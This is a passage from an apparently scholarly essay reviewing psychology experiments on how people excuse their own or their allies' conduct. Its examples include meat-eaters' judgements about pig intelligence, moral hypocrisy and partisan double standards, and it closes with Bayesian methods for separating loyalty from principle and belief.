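| Tapirs | 62.2 | 78.3 | 16.1 |
| Trablans | 54.4 | 77.2 | 22.8 |
| Pigs, own reaction | 33.5 | 42.9 | 9.5 |
| Pigs, John's reaction | 29.3 | 59.6 | 30.3 |

The data support a milder claim than Piazza and Loughnan's conclusion that intelligence doesn't matter to people when they eat the animal themselves. Neither difference for participants' own view of pigs was significant, but both were about 9 points in the expected direction, and together they would be on the border of significance (*p* of about .05). The comparison between species also found no significant evidence that intelligence mattered less for pigs than for the other animals (*p* = .32). The margin of error for pigs ran from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 23, which easily includes the 16 points for tapirs.

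There are innocent explanations for a smaller effect too. Someone who has just heard of trablans has almost nothing except their intelligence to go on, while everybody already knows a good deal about pigs, so one more fact should count for less. The participants were also less willing to believe that pigs are stupid, and rated the unintelligent pigs as cleverer than the unintelligent trablans. And the experimenters excluded people who didn't eat pork, some of whom may have given it up precisely because pigs are clever. (They excluded only 16 people for this reason, so it can't explain much.)

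The comparison with John is statistically stronger, and the result held in a second sample of 168 people. People expect the news about pigs to affect John far more than it affects them. Perhaps they disregard the news when it threatens their own habit of eating pork. But they may also overestimate how much any information changes people, and a story about a dog owner who learns that pigs are cleverer than dogs is likely to make readers imagine him feeling guilty. An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking people to predict a stranger's reaction to news that threatens nobody's habits.

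### Not looking

A person who never learns that pigs are clever doesn't have to disregard that fact. In *Unpalatable truths*, Leach, Piazza and colleagues (2022) found that among 311 British meat-eaters, those more committed to eating meat were more likely to prefer not to know about the sentience of farm animals (a correlation of .26).

Two further studies offered 429 people a choice of articles. Those more committed to eating meat were less interested in articles about intelligent pigs, but no less interested in articles about intelligent dogs or the limits of pigs' intelligence. They therefore seem to have been avoiding evidence that pigs are intelligent, rather than lacking interest in pigs.

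In the last two studies, 707 people browsed a website that showed them pop-up windows about the minds of farm animals or companion animals. People more committed to eating meat closed the windows about farm animals faster than others did, but kept the windows about companion animals open just as long. Only 42 people clicked a link to read more, which is too few to conclude much from.

All of these relationships were weak. Leach and colleagues also measured people's commitment to meat without trying to change it. Even committed meat-eaters tended to prefer articles about clever animals to articles about stupid ones.

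Avoidance is easier to study with money, because an experimenter can control what there is to find out. Just before the 2022 midterm elections, economists recruited 1,698 American Democrats and Republicans and offered each a choice between $1.80 and $1.50. When participants knew that taking $1.80 would leave their partner with $0.30, while taking $1.50 would give their partner $1.50 too, about 20 per cent took the larger sum if their partner belonged to their own party, and 40 per cent took it if their partner belonged to the other party.

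Other participants saw only their own payments. They knew that the larger payment was equally likely to be good or bad for their partner, and that they could find out which by clicking a button for free. About two thirds never clicked, whichever party their partner belonged to. When the larger payment did hurt the partner, 52 per cent now chose it if the partner belonged to their own party, and 61 per cent if the partner belonged to the opposing party.

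Someone who would take the money anyway has no reason to click to reveal the payments. But only a fifth knowingly took money from their own side, so many of those who didn't look would probably have shared if they had known. Some may have been in a hurry. Hiding the payments roughly halved the advantage that people gave their own party, from 21 percentage points to 10, mostly because of a change among Republicans. Loyalty apparently made participants reluctant to be seen (or to see themselves) cheating an ally, but did not make them want to find out whether they were doing so. The experiment shows how people avoid an awkward question, but leaves open how they would answer it, because participants gave no moral verdicts.

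### Normal, necessary and somebody else's decision

Leach and colleagues also cite survey research in which people more committed to meat were more likely to call eating it necessary, natural, normal and nice. If people needed meat to stay healthy, that would be a good reason to eat it, so the first defence depends only on whether they do. "Normal" is a much weaker defence. Anyone who relies on it has to accept the same defence of eating dogs in places where that is normal, which people are often unwilling to do.

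Meat-eaters can also shift responsibility to others. They can say that the farmer caged the pig, that the supermarket wanted to buy it cheaply, and that one shopper's decision makes no difference to either. The last claim may be true, but philosophers disagree about whether it excuses the shopper. The meat experiments described above don't test this kind of excuse, but an older series of experiments on fairness comes close to testing it.

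C. Daniel Batson, an American psychologist, and his colleagues asked students to divide two tasks between themselves and another participant. One task offered a chance to win a prize and the other was dull. Most students took the better task, though very few said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do. In a later version, the experimenters suggested that flipping a coin would be fair and provided one. About half the students flipped it, and around nine in ten of these still ended up with the better task, though chance would have given it to only about half. They also considered their decision more moral than students who had not flipped the coin. Batson called this moral hypocrisy, the wish to appear moral, even to oneself, while avoiding the sacrifice that being moral requires.

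In 2007, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested whether people judge the same act more leniently when they do it themselves. Some participants could give themselves a short, easy task and leave a long, tedious one to somebody else, and nearly all of them did. Others watched a stranger do the same thing. People rated their own choice as fairer than observers rated the stranger's. Observers were also lenient towards a stranger whom the experimenters had placed in the same arbitrary group as them.

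In a 2008 follow-up, participants who had to remember a string of digits while giving their ratings judged themselves as harshly as they judged others. Valdesolo and DeSteno concluded that people see at once that they have been unfair, and need spare attention to talk themselves out of that judgement. People usually know more about their own reasons than about a stranger's, but this result makes it less likely that such knowledge justifies any of their leniency toward themselves.

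Both experiments used small samples of students. The failed 2024 replication that FORRT lists concerned group membership, so it casts more doubt on the leniency towards one's own group than on the effect of the digits.

### From benefit to bias

People who decide that a practice is wrong often give it up, so those who still take part will mostly approve of it even if nobody is biased. The fact that someone eats meat is therefore not enough reason to dismiss their defence of it. Suppose that 20 out of 100 meat-eaters come to think that eating meat is wrong, for good reasons or bad, and 15 of them stop. Only 5 of the 85 who still eat meat (about 6 per cent) condemn it, while all 15 who stopped do. Judgements would match diet in 95 of the 100 people, even though appetite had influenced nobody's judgement.

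Random assignment avoids this problem. Whether someone is about to taste beef or an apple has no bearing on what cows can feel, so it shouldn't affect her opinion of cows. However, the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth, because that would require evidence about cows themselves. The people expecting apples may have overestimated what cows can feel, and expecting beef may have made the others more realistic.

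People who benefit from a practice may still be right to defend it. Surgeons earn their living from surgery, for example, and surgery is permissible. Benefiting from a practice is a reason to check someone's arguments for it more carefully, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong.

People who don't take part in a practice can also have motives for judging it as they do. A vegetarian who has turned down her grandmother's cooking for 20 years would be unhappy to learn that animals feel nothing. Vegetarians and vegans tend to credit animals, including commonly disliked ones, with more mental ability than omnivores do. This belief may have led them to give up meat, or they may have come to it afterwards. A reformer may also enjoy other people's admiration, and condemning a practice requires little sacrifice from someone who never wanted to take part in it.

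### Can species or relationships justify the difference?

Meat-eaters can also deny that they need an excuse. Parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and few people call that a bias. Similarly, someone who takes a dog into her home has accepted a responsibility for it that she doesn't have for a pig on a farm. If relationships can create such duties, a pig's intelligence doesn't by itself determine what she owes it, and she isn't making an excuse when she gives the pig less weight than her dog.

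This justifies her special concern for her own dog, but it justifies less well her anger at people who eat dogs in another country, since she has no relationship with those dogs. She could say that humans have bred dogs for thousands of years to trust people, and that killing any dog betrays that trust. But humans have also bred pigs, which depend on their farmers for everything.

Species membership might be a reason in its own right to favour humans. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that human beings may favour their own kind without pointing to a further property, such as intelligence, that makes humans more valuable. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, report that people who value humans above animals tend to share some social attitudes associated with racism and sexism, such as a preference for hierarchy between groups. This finding is about the people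 who hold the view and doesn't show that the view is mistaken. Caviola and Capraro also distinguish valuing humans above animals from valuing some animals above others. Williams's argument covers only the first, so someone who eats pork but condemns eating dogs still needs a defence of the second.

Neither defence fits how Piazza and Loughnan's participants rated tapirs. The participants were British pork-eaters, and few of them can have had a relationship with a tapir. They read the same description of each animal's intelligence and much the same account of its life on a farm, yet they gave the clever tapir 78 points and the clever pig 53. They may have had a reason to favour tapirs, such as a belief that tapirs are rare, but that wouldn't explain why trablans, which are fictional, scored 77.

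## Judging political allies and opponents by different standards

People also excuse acts they took no part in and gained nothing from if the person responsible is on their side. There are many examples in politics, but they rarely prove much, because two real scandals nearly always differ in more than the party involved. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing a scandal and changing only the politician's party.

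In an identity-swap experiment, participants judge the same conduct, but some read that a Democrat did it and others that a Republican did. Some experiments vary the victim's party instead. Supporters of both parties have to judge each version, because Republicans who excuse a Republican's lie more readily than Democrats do may just be more forgiving of lies in general. The double standard is the extra leniency that people show their own side, averaged over the two parties. In most of these experiments, each participant judges only one version, so the results measure double standards in groups rather than in individuals.

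### False claims by politicians

Galak and Critcher (2022), in *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*, ran four experiments with 1,839 Americans. Participants saw a realistic newspaper page about Steve Wooley, usually described as a state legislator in New Mexico. It reported that he had made a false claim about immigration, the minimum wage or school vouchers. Participants rated how likely it was that the claim was true and that Wooley believed it, then how justifiable it was to make the claim, from −3 (very much not justifiable) to +3 (very much justifiable).

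| Participants | Republican politician | Democratic politician |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −0.13 | −0.75 |
| Liberals | −0.94 | −0.22 |

On average, people rated a politician from their own side 0.67 points higher than one from the other side. If the experiment had included only the fictional Republican, the gap between conservatives' and liberals' ratings would have been 0.81 points, because conservatives were slightly more lenient than liberals across the two politicians.

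These figures are adjusted for differences in whether people thought the claim was true and whether they thought Wooley believed it. People were more likely to believe a false claim when it came from their own side. Without the adjustment, the gap is wider, and people on Wooley's side rated his falsehood as slightly more justifiable than not.

Swapping the speaker's party also changed the falsehood, because the Republican and the Democrat took opposite sides of each issue. In a later experiment, for example, the Democrat claimed that raising the minimum wage always reduces unemployment, while the Republican claimed that it always increases unemployment. Participants may therefore have excused a falsehood because it served a cause they supported, whatever the speaker's party.

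Two further experiments, with 746 people, suggest that the cause a falsehood serves matters. Wooley either made a false claim in support of a policy or invented a detail about his past that gave him a personal connection to the issue. The gap was 0.84 points for the policy claims and 0.18 points for the personal ones. The smaller gap was not statistically significant, though the margin of error allows for a gap of up to 0.44. People also favoured their own side less when the falsehoods were meant to keep eligible voters from voting, even though these could help their party win.

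Galak and Critcher think that a false claim about policy shows loyalty to the party's goals. Participants from both parties agreed that Wooley, who made such a claim, could be trusted more by his own party than by the other. Participants from his party who held this view were more inclined to excuse the falsehood.

### Putting names into a moral questionnaire

People can judge two politicians differently while believing they apply the same principle to both, as the students who judged Chip and Tyrone apparently did. *Political double standards in reliance on moral foundations* (Eriksson, Simpson and Strimling, 2019) looked for a more blatant double standard, in which people openly give a principle more weight for one group than for another.

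Eriksson and colleagues adapted the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard survey that asks how relevant various considerations are to judging right and wrong. In items such as "whether or not someone acted unfairly", they replaced "someone" with either "conservatives" or "liberals". They expected people to give more weight to wrongs suffered by their own side and less weight to wrongs committed by it.

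In the first study, 286 Americans answered the questionnaire about one of the two groups. The researchers sorted the items into 11 types, such as unfair treatment suffered and unfair treatment committed. They found a significant double standard in seven types, but not in the other four, which included cruelty and disloyalty by the named group.

The next studies added corporations, which American conservatives tend to like more than liberals do, and the news media, which liberals tend to like more. The table shows the size of the double standards as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that an effect explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. By convention, .01 is small, .06 is medium and .14 is large.

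| Consideration | Conservatives and liberals, US | Corporations and news media, US | Corporations and news media, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government interferes with them too much | .06 | .14 | .02 |
| They suffer | .05 | .04 | .00 |
| Others treat them unfairly or deny their rights | .09 | .10 | .00 |
| They disrespect authority or cause disorder | .03 | .07 | .01 |

The first row is the weakest evidence of a double standard, because that item asks people whether they agree with a statement. A conservative who thinks the government regulates companies heavily and newspapers lightly could apply the same principle to both and still answer differently about them. The largest result in the paper (partial eta squared of .54) has the same problem, since it comes from agreement with the statement that conservatives, or liberals, interfere too much in the business of government.

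On the other items, Americans gave less weight to the suffering of "conservatives" or "liberals" than to that of "people". Eriksson and colleagues suggest that some participants thought they were being asked whether a victim's politics should matter. Anyone who answered "not at all relevant" for that reason was being impartial. But impartial people should give the same answer about both groups, so they can't explain why conservatives' and liberals' suffering received different weight.

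Eriksson and colleagues think the double standards were so small in Britain because views of corporations and the media are less tied to politics there. In a later American study, they asked participants how warmly they felt towards each group, and most of the double standards disappeared when the analysis controlled for these feelings. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. Warmth towards conservatives correlated at .74 with being conservative, so the analysis could hardly separate the two. Participants also reported their feelings after answering the moral questions.

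### Violence and undemocratic acts

Excusing a politician's false claim does little harm compared with excusing an assault. In *Mind the Gap*, Berntzen, Cappelen and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about a scenario in which members of one party disrupt the other party's legal rally without violence, and some of those attending beat the disrupters. The analysis covers about 1,640 people who supported or leaned towards a party.

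Participants rated the beating from 1 (completely unjustified) to 7 (completely justified). Their ratings averaged 3.06 when the victims were political opponents and 2.28 when the victims were from their own party. The gap is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, judging by the reported test statistic. When no party was named, the average fell in between. Among strong Republicans, 30 per cent considered the beating at least somewhat justified when the victims were Democrats, compared with 11 per cent when they were Republicans. Among strong Democrats, 27 per cent did so when the victims were Republicans, compared with 10 per cent when they were Democrats.

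The design changes the attackers' party and the victims' party together, as Berntzen and colleagues acknowledge. The gap could therefore come from people excusing allies who attack or from caring less about opponents who get hurt. The victims had also provoked the attack, so people may have disagreed about how much the victims were to blame.

Experiments on undemocratic acts have found similar favouritism. *Partisan or Principled?* (2025), by the political scientist Paul Teas, reports two experiments with 2,352 people in total. According to Petrova's *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* (2026), officials in the first experiment cut the time allowed for postal voting, ignored warnings about hacked voting machines or vetoed a popular bill from the opposition. Each act helped the participant's party, hurt it or had no stated effect on it. Supporters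 of both parties objected less when the act helped their side.

Republicans rated the acts that helped them as fairer but not more democratic. They apparently recognised that these acts broke democratic norms but still considered the acts acceptable. They did not need to deny what had happened, unlike people who excuse a false claim by insisting that it is true.

Partisans also switch positions when the presidency changes hands. *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (2021) compares American surveys from 2012 and 2019, focusing on people who felt much more warmly towards their own party than towards the other. In 2012, under a Democratic president, these Republicans supported constitutional protections and these Democrats opposed them. In 2019, under a Republican president, the positions were reversed. The surveys concern real presidents rather than an imaginary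 governor, but the two presidents behaved differently, so the comparison does not hold conduct constant.

### How people treat opponents themselves

Hull, Warren and Smith (2024), in *Politics makes bastards of us all*, compared people's moral standards in politics and in private life. Across four samples totalling 2,472 adults, participants answered nearly identical questions about people and about politicians. Moser (2024), in *Study shows politics bend moral judgments, tolerance*, reports that participants were more willing to behave immorally, and to tolerate immoral behaviour, in political settings. Dislike of the other side explained much of this difference.

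Changing "person" to "politician" changes more than group membership, since politicians have power and their actions may have larger consequences. Participants also tolerated about as much from a politician they liked as from a friend, so some of their leniency may be what people show anyone they like. The news site PsyPost reports that participants relaxed their standards more for what they themselves might do to political opponents than for wrongs by politicians they supported.

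Those answers were hypothetical, but *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* (Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with money at stake, run in the months before the 2024 presidential election. In the first, 346 people played a trust game. Person A has $2.50 and can keep it or send it to Person B. If A sends it, B can either give both players $3.75 or take $11 and leave A with nothing. Participants decided what they would do as B if A supported their own party, if A supported the other party, and if they didn't know A's politics. One participant in ten was paid for one of their decisions. As B, 33.5 per cent took the $11 when A was an ally, and 53.5 per cent took it when A was an opponent.

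Greed could explain part of this, so the second experiment, with 494 people, removed the reward for betraying A. Person B received $2.50 either way and decided only whether A got $3.75 or nothing. B gave A nothing in 8.1 per cent of cases when A was an ally and in 34.0 per cent when A was an opponent. At least a quarter of participants, and at most about a third, would therefore punish a trusting opponent, at no benefit to themselves, but reward an ally.

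Before deciding, participants rated what they should do, from 1 (give A nothing) to 7 (give A the money). The average rating was 6.42 for an ally, 6.31 for a stranger and 5.14 for an opponent. Among those who gave an opponent nothing, the average was 2.88, and 45.8 per cent chose 1. Fetchenhauer and colleagues conclude that these participants were fully convinced that they were right. This is true of many of them, but with an average of 2.88, others may have been less sure or acted against their own judgement. "Should" can also mean "would be wise to", but that reading makes more sense in the first experiment, where betrayal paid $11.

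The third experiment, with 1,002 people, tested whether feelings cause the double standard. Half of the participants watched a video in which people with opposing views get to know each other. Those who watched it liked their opponents slightly more afterwards, by 0.14 standard deviations, and 21.9 per cent of them gave an opponent nothing, compared with 28.5 per cent of those who had not watched it. But the video did not significantly reduce the share who were nasty only to opponents (*p* = .075). The test is weak because the video changed liking so little.

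Across the three experiments, participants consistently treated opponents worse than strangers, but only sometimes treated allies better. This pattern does not seem to be general. In another experiment, Americans read about a student who sent death threats to a professor. They wanted a harsher penalty if the professor belonged to their own party, but wanted about the same penalty whether the professor belonged to the other party or the story did not mention the professor's party.

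In experiments that PsyPost describes, participants rated political opponents as less moral even when the opponents had treated them fairly or generously. They were playing the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. This result does not show that party mattered more than fairness, because that would require participants to rate a generous opponent below a stingy ally.

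### How much the act itself still matters

People sometimes disapprove of what their own side does. In the rally experiment, average ratings of the beating were on the unjustified side of the scale even when the victims were opponents. Ratings also depended on the provocation, averaging 2.44 when the disrupters had only shouted and 3.00 when they had physically obstructed the event. This difference of 0.56 points is about three quarters as large as the gap between the parties.

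Obstruction is a fairly small step up from shouting, so the comparison doesn't show that party counts for more than conduct in general. If the attackers had killed someone, conduct would presumably have mattered more. But the more severe provocation did not make people more even-handed. The gap between the parties was 0.69 points for shouting and 0.87 for obstruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

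Howard, Cervone and Motyl (2022), in *Could Your Candidate Shoot Someone on 5th Avenue and not Lose Votes?*, tested a much wider range of wrongs. Each of 493 participants made 70 choices between a candidate from the other party and one from their own whose wrongdoing ranged from minor to very serious. People became less likely to vote for their own candidate as the wrongdoing became worse, and they tended to switch when the candidate had stolen more than $10,000 or injured an innocent person badly enough to need extensive treatment. On average, they were still more likely than not to vote for a candidate from their own party who had smuggled drugs to sell.

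However, people may vote for a candidate whose conduct they condemn. Someone may think smuggling is very wrong and still prefer a smuggler who shares her views on taxes to an honest opponent who doesn't. These results are therefore better evidence of how much people will tolerate from their own candidates than of how much they excuse.

### Experiments that found no double standard

In *Double Standards and Moral Misperceptions Among Political Partisans*, Buterbaugh, Ng and Gawronski (2026) studied 455 Democrats and Republicans. Both groups perceived their opponents as more spiteful and more supportive of undemocratic candidates and political violence. Buterbaugh and colleagues found no double standard on their other measures.

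The three differences they did find concern people's beliefs about their opponents, and such beliefs are often exaggerated. In *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, Puryear, Kubin and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans both overestimate how many of their opponents approve of things like embezzlement. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that liberals and conservatives each expected the typical member of their own side to respect moral norms more than the typical opponent, by 0.45 to 0.83 standard deviations. The two groups' own answers to moral dilemmas showed no reliable difference in respect for moral norms.

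The findings of no double standard deserve some weight. If Buterbaugh and colleagues compared two halves of their sample, they had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.26 standard deviations, so they would probably have detected a gap as large as the rally experiment's. They could easily have missed a gap of 0.1. Their results come from a conference poster, and a full paper may report different results.

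An earlier study of political killings also found no partisan bias. Berntzen and colleagues suggest this was because hardly anybody approved of the killings, so approval could not differ much between the parties. If so, the double standard is easiest to find for acts that people are already somewhat willing to excuse, such as a beating after a provocation.

Double standards also vary between people. In the rally experiment, the gap was largest among strong partisans. Loustau, Padilla Fong and Young (2025), in *Social identity complexity mitigates outgroup derogation in moral judgment*, found that people who saw less overlap among the groups they belonged to judged the other side less harshly. For example, a Republican who doesn't expect others at her church to vote as she does may judge Democrats less severely.

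### Do left and right differ?

In most of these experiments, people on both sides showed double standards of similar size. In Galak and Critcher's first four experiments, changing the politician's party moved conservatives' ratings by 0.62 points and liberals' by 0.72. The rally and money experiments found no substantial difference between Democrats and Republicans either.

Some studies did find Republicans more lenient towards their own side. In the candidate study, Republicans kept voting for their own party's candidate through more severe wrongdoing than Democrats did. But the wrongdoer always came from the participant's party, so the difference could reflect loyalty, a more forgiving attitude to wrongdoing, or a stronger dislike of the alternative.

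*Partisan Differences in Voters' Desire for Punishment* reports that the differences depended on how serious voters considered a politician's wrong. When they considered it minor, Republicans wanted more punishment than Democrats did, especially for a politician from the other party. When they considered it moderate or serious, Democrats wanted more punishment and did not favour their own side. This comparison may hide some bias, because loyalty can affect how serious a wrong seems. Democrats who dismiss an ally's offence as minor are not counted among those who considered it serious, so the Democrats who are counted look impartial.

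People on the left sometimes show the larger gap. In the first study in *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals*, people felt less empathy for political opponents who were suffering, mainly among liberals. The study was too small to establish that liberals and conservatives differed, and the gap it measured was in empathy rather than moral judgement. Judging an opponent immoral did seem to explain some of that gap.

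Two groups can also judge the same cases differently even if they favour their own side equally. In four studies with 4,828 people, *Political Orientation and Moral Judgment of Sexual Misconduct* found that liberals and conservatives were both more lenient towards alleged perpetrators who shared their politics. Conservatives were also generally more likely to blame the alleged victims, a difference that is separate from favouring their own side.

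Teas's experiments suggest that people's judgements depend more on the issue than on their party. In the first, Republicans objected less than Democrats to restrictions on postal voting, even when the restrictions did not help their party, and a partisan advantage affected their judgements more. Both differences disappeared in the second experiment, which used scenarios about closing polling stations and banning members of a political group from running for office. Teas thinks postal voting was a special case because politicians had spent years attacking or defending it.

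## Telling group loyalty from principle and from factual belief

A voter who condemns an opponent's lie and excuses a similar lie by an ally looks partisan, but she could be doing any of the following:

- applying an impartial principle and slipping on one of the two cases;
- letting group allegiance affect her verdicts, although she doesn't think it should;
- relying on different factual beliefs, for example that the opponent lied to gain power and the ally lied to protect someone;
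- following a sincere principle that people owe loyalty to their own side.

Someone who judges two politicians differently for similar conduct is morally inconsistent if she made a mistake, or if group loyalty influenced her judgement without her approval. She isn't inconsistent if she believes the politicians had different motives, or that loyalty justifies judging them differently, because she can then name a difference between them that she accepts as relevant.

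### What a pair of verdicts can show

Suppose she departs from her settled view 10 per cent of the time. If she is impartial and thinks both lies are wrong, the chance that she condemns only the opponent is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, as in the earlier calculation for unsteady judges. If allegiance determines her settled view, which is then to condemn the opponent and excuse the ally, that chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

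Her two verdicts are therefore nine times as likely under allegiance as under impartiality, a likelihood ratio of 9. If her slips are independent, three such pairs give a ratio of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. An observer should multiply the ratio by his initial odds that she is partisan rather than impartial. If he initially thought she was nine times as likely to be impartial as partisan, one pair should make him consider the two equally likely, and three pairs should make him consider partisanship 81 times as likely as impartiality.

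The observer has to count all of her pairs, though. Each pair in which she condemns both lies supports impartiality by 9 to 1. An impartial person who judges 20 pairs has a 27 per cent chance of favouring her own side in at least three of them, so a critic who searches her record and reports only those three has shown very little. The ratio for allegiance is also smaller if allegiance decides only half of her pairs and she judges the rest impartially. One pair in which she favours her own side then supports allegiance by 5 to 1, and three such pairs support it by 125 to 1.

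More pairs of verdicts don't help to separate allegiance from factual belief. Someone who believes that opponents act from worse motives also intends to condemn the opponent and excuse the ally, so she too gives this pair of verdicts with probability 0.81. So does someone who believes in loyalty as a principle. The likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations therefore stays at 1 to 1, however many pairs are collected.

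### The prior-belief objection

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raise this problem for two standard designs in political psychology. In one, participants read about a study with the same methods but a conclusion that either suits their politics or doesn't. In the other, they read the same information, endorsed by either their own side or the opposing side. Researchers usually attribute any difference in the answers to what participants want to believe. Tappin and colleagues argue that changing the version also affects other things that influence reasoning, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of motivation.

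These designs concern facts and policies, but the same objection applies to identity-swap experiments on moral judgement. Changing a politician from a Democrat to a Republican changes whether the reader wants to excuse him, but also what she assumes about his honesty, his reasons and anything else the story leaves out.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this an observational equivalence problem. They imagine a climate sceptic who dismisses a scientific report and accepts an article about a climate hoax. He may be protecting his existing belief, or trying to get the right answer but trusting the news source more than the scientists. Either way, he ends up with the same belief. They argue that there is little clear evidence for or against motivated reasoning, not that it is rare.

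These beliefs don't have to be true or fair. Partisans often overestimate how many of their opponents accept blatant wrongs, and someone who sincerely holds such a belief may judge an opponent harshly while applying the same rule to everyone.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich replies that people's prior beliefs may themselves result from wishful reasoning. In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, the philosopher Daniel Williams (2023) answers that this may be true, but the experiments provide no evidence of it because they don't show where participants got their beliefs. Allegiance could therefore have shaped a voter's opinion of the other party years before the experiment, and have no further effect on her verdict today.

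### Kahan's test

Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, agrees that many experiments don't show motivated reasoning. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) starts from Bayes' theorem, which says that a person should multiply her prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. In Kahan's invented example, Daphne, a Democrat, begins with odds of 1 to 2 that humans are the main cause of global warming. Rita, a Republican, begins with odds of 1 to 100. Both read a study and agree that it favours human causes by 3 to 1. Daphne's odds rise to 3 to 2, so she now thinks humans are probably responsible. Rita's rise to 3 to 100, so she still thinks they are not. A survey would show that the study had divided the parties further, even though both women gave it the same weight.

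Kahan calls reasoning politically motivated when the weight people give to evidence depends on whether it suits their group. To test for this, an experimenter should keep the evidence the same and change what the group has at stake. In one such experiment, people rated the evidence for global warming after reading either about the need for stricter limits on emissions or about geoengineering, a technological remedy that might avoid limits on industry. Those who favoured free markets found the evidence stronger after reading about geoengineering, while those who distrusted markets found it less convincing. Prior beliefs about the climate can't easily explain this, because the remedy isn't evidence about whether humans caused the problem. But people who like markets may trust scientists more when the scientists suggest a market-friendly remedy, so Druckman and McGrath's alternative remains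 possible.

Druckman and McGrath describe another experiment that tried to change people's goals directly. Participants read about an American energy law with an endorsement from one party or the other. Those who were not prompted to be accurate supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. The endorsements had no effect on participants who expected to have to justify their position. This suggests the others were not simply using the endorsements as evidence. However, the instructions may have encouraged some participants to cheer for their party rather than say what they believed.

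### Is the same act really the same?

Ditto and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, combined 51 experiments in which people evaluated nearly identical information that either suited their politics or didn't. The average correlation between political fit and evaluation was .245, so political fit accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in evaluations. Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that it is rational to judge new information in light of what one already believes.

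Ditto, Clark and colleagues reply in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* with an experiment in which people judged the same dirty campaign trick as more wrong when the opposing party used it. They argue that a low opinion of the other party might justify expecting more dirty tricks from it, but not judging the same trick more harshly. This argument is convincing only if the description of the trick leaves no room for different motives. If participants aren't told why the campaign used the trick, those who think their own party has better people will probably imagine a better reason when their own party uses it.

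Their other example is harder to explain without group loyalty. People were more likely to accept an ambiguous ballot mark as a valid vote if it favoured their own candidate. A voter's motives don't affect whether a mark meets the rules, and a good opinion of the candidate doesn't make the mark any clearer.

Williams accepts that the standard experiments can't settle the matter, but thinks the wider pattern of evidence favours motivated reasoning. He compares partisans to press secretaries, who concede facts they can't deny and then interpret them as favourably as they can. During the Iraq War, Democrats and Republicans came to agree on the number of American casualties, but disagreed about whether that number was high. Prior beliefs about the war could explain some of this disagreement. Williams has stronger evidence from experiments in which people are randomly assigned to argue for one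 side and their beliefs then shift towards it. Prior beliefs are unlikely to explain that shift, since randomly assigned groups should start with similar beliefs.

*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) compares the effects of party and of arguing. In the first experiment, Americans read about real ballot proposals, along with reasons for and against them and endorsements from their own party or the other one. Some saw the endorsements before the reasons, and others saw them after. If people treat an endorsement as one more piece of evidence, the order shouldn't affect their final opinion, but if it makes them want to support the proposal, they should read the reasons less fairly when the endorsement comes first. Endorsements had a large effect, but it was no larger when they came first.

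The second experiment randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people assigned to argue for the proposal were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may matter more than partisanship by itself. If this also applies to moral verdicts, a voter may be fairer when she fills in a survey than when she defends her senator in conversation. However, the order test detects only allegiance that changes how people read other information. It would miss a voter who reads everything fairly but then judges the politician more leniently for being an ally.

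Little and Nunnari also describe an experiment by Michael Thaler, published in 2024. Each participant first gives a number that she thinks the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. She then receives a message that the answer is higher, or that it is lower, and judges whether the message is true. Since she considers both equally likely, her prior beliefs give her no reason to trust one message more than the other. Participants still trusted messages more when they moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted. This is good evidence that preferences affect factual beliefs, but the method needs a question with a correct numerical answer, which "How wrong was the lie?" doesn't have.

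### Designs that separate the explanations

For moral verdicts, an experimenter can combine several simpler tests. The table shows what each explanation predicts about a politician's lie.

| Explanation | The story states the same motives for both | Both cases appear side by side, motives left open | Should the politician's party matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial principle with error | Same verdict, apart from slips | Same verdict, apart from slips | No |
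| Group allegiance | Harsher on the opponent | Smaller difference, if she notices it | No |
| Different factual beliefs | Same verdict, if she believes the story | Harsher on the opponent | No |
| Principle of loyalty | Harsher on the opponent | Harsher on the opponent | Yes |

A story could give both politicians the same motive by quoting private emails in which each admits that his claim is false and that he is making it to win an election. A person with different beliefs about the two parties then has no reason to treat the lies differently, and the chance that she condemns only the opponent falls from 0.81 to 0.09. If someone does condemn only the opponent, that pair of verdicts favours allegiance over factual belief by 9 to 1.

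This works only if participants believe the story, and the students who read about Julie and Mark did not. Suppose 40 per cent of the people who expect worse motives from opponents still expect them despite the emails. The chance of the partisan pair is then 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.81, or about 0.38, so one pair favours allegiance by only about 2 to 1. If the same people disbelieve every story, adding pairs cannot raise this ratio above 2.5 to 1. Experimenters should therefore ask participants afterwards what they thought the motives were.

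*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party endorsements, while effortful thinking by itself did not. This suggests that people partly use a party label to fill in what they haven't learned, so giving them details about a policy may reduce their reliance on the label even if it doesn't settle every fact.

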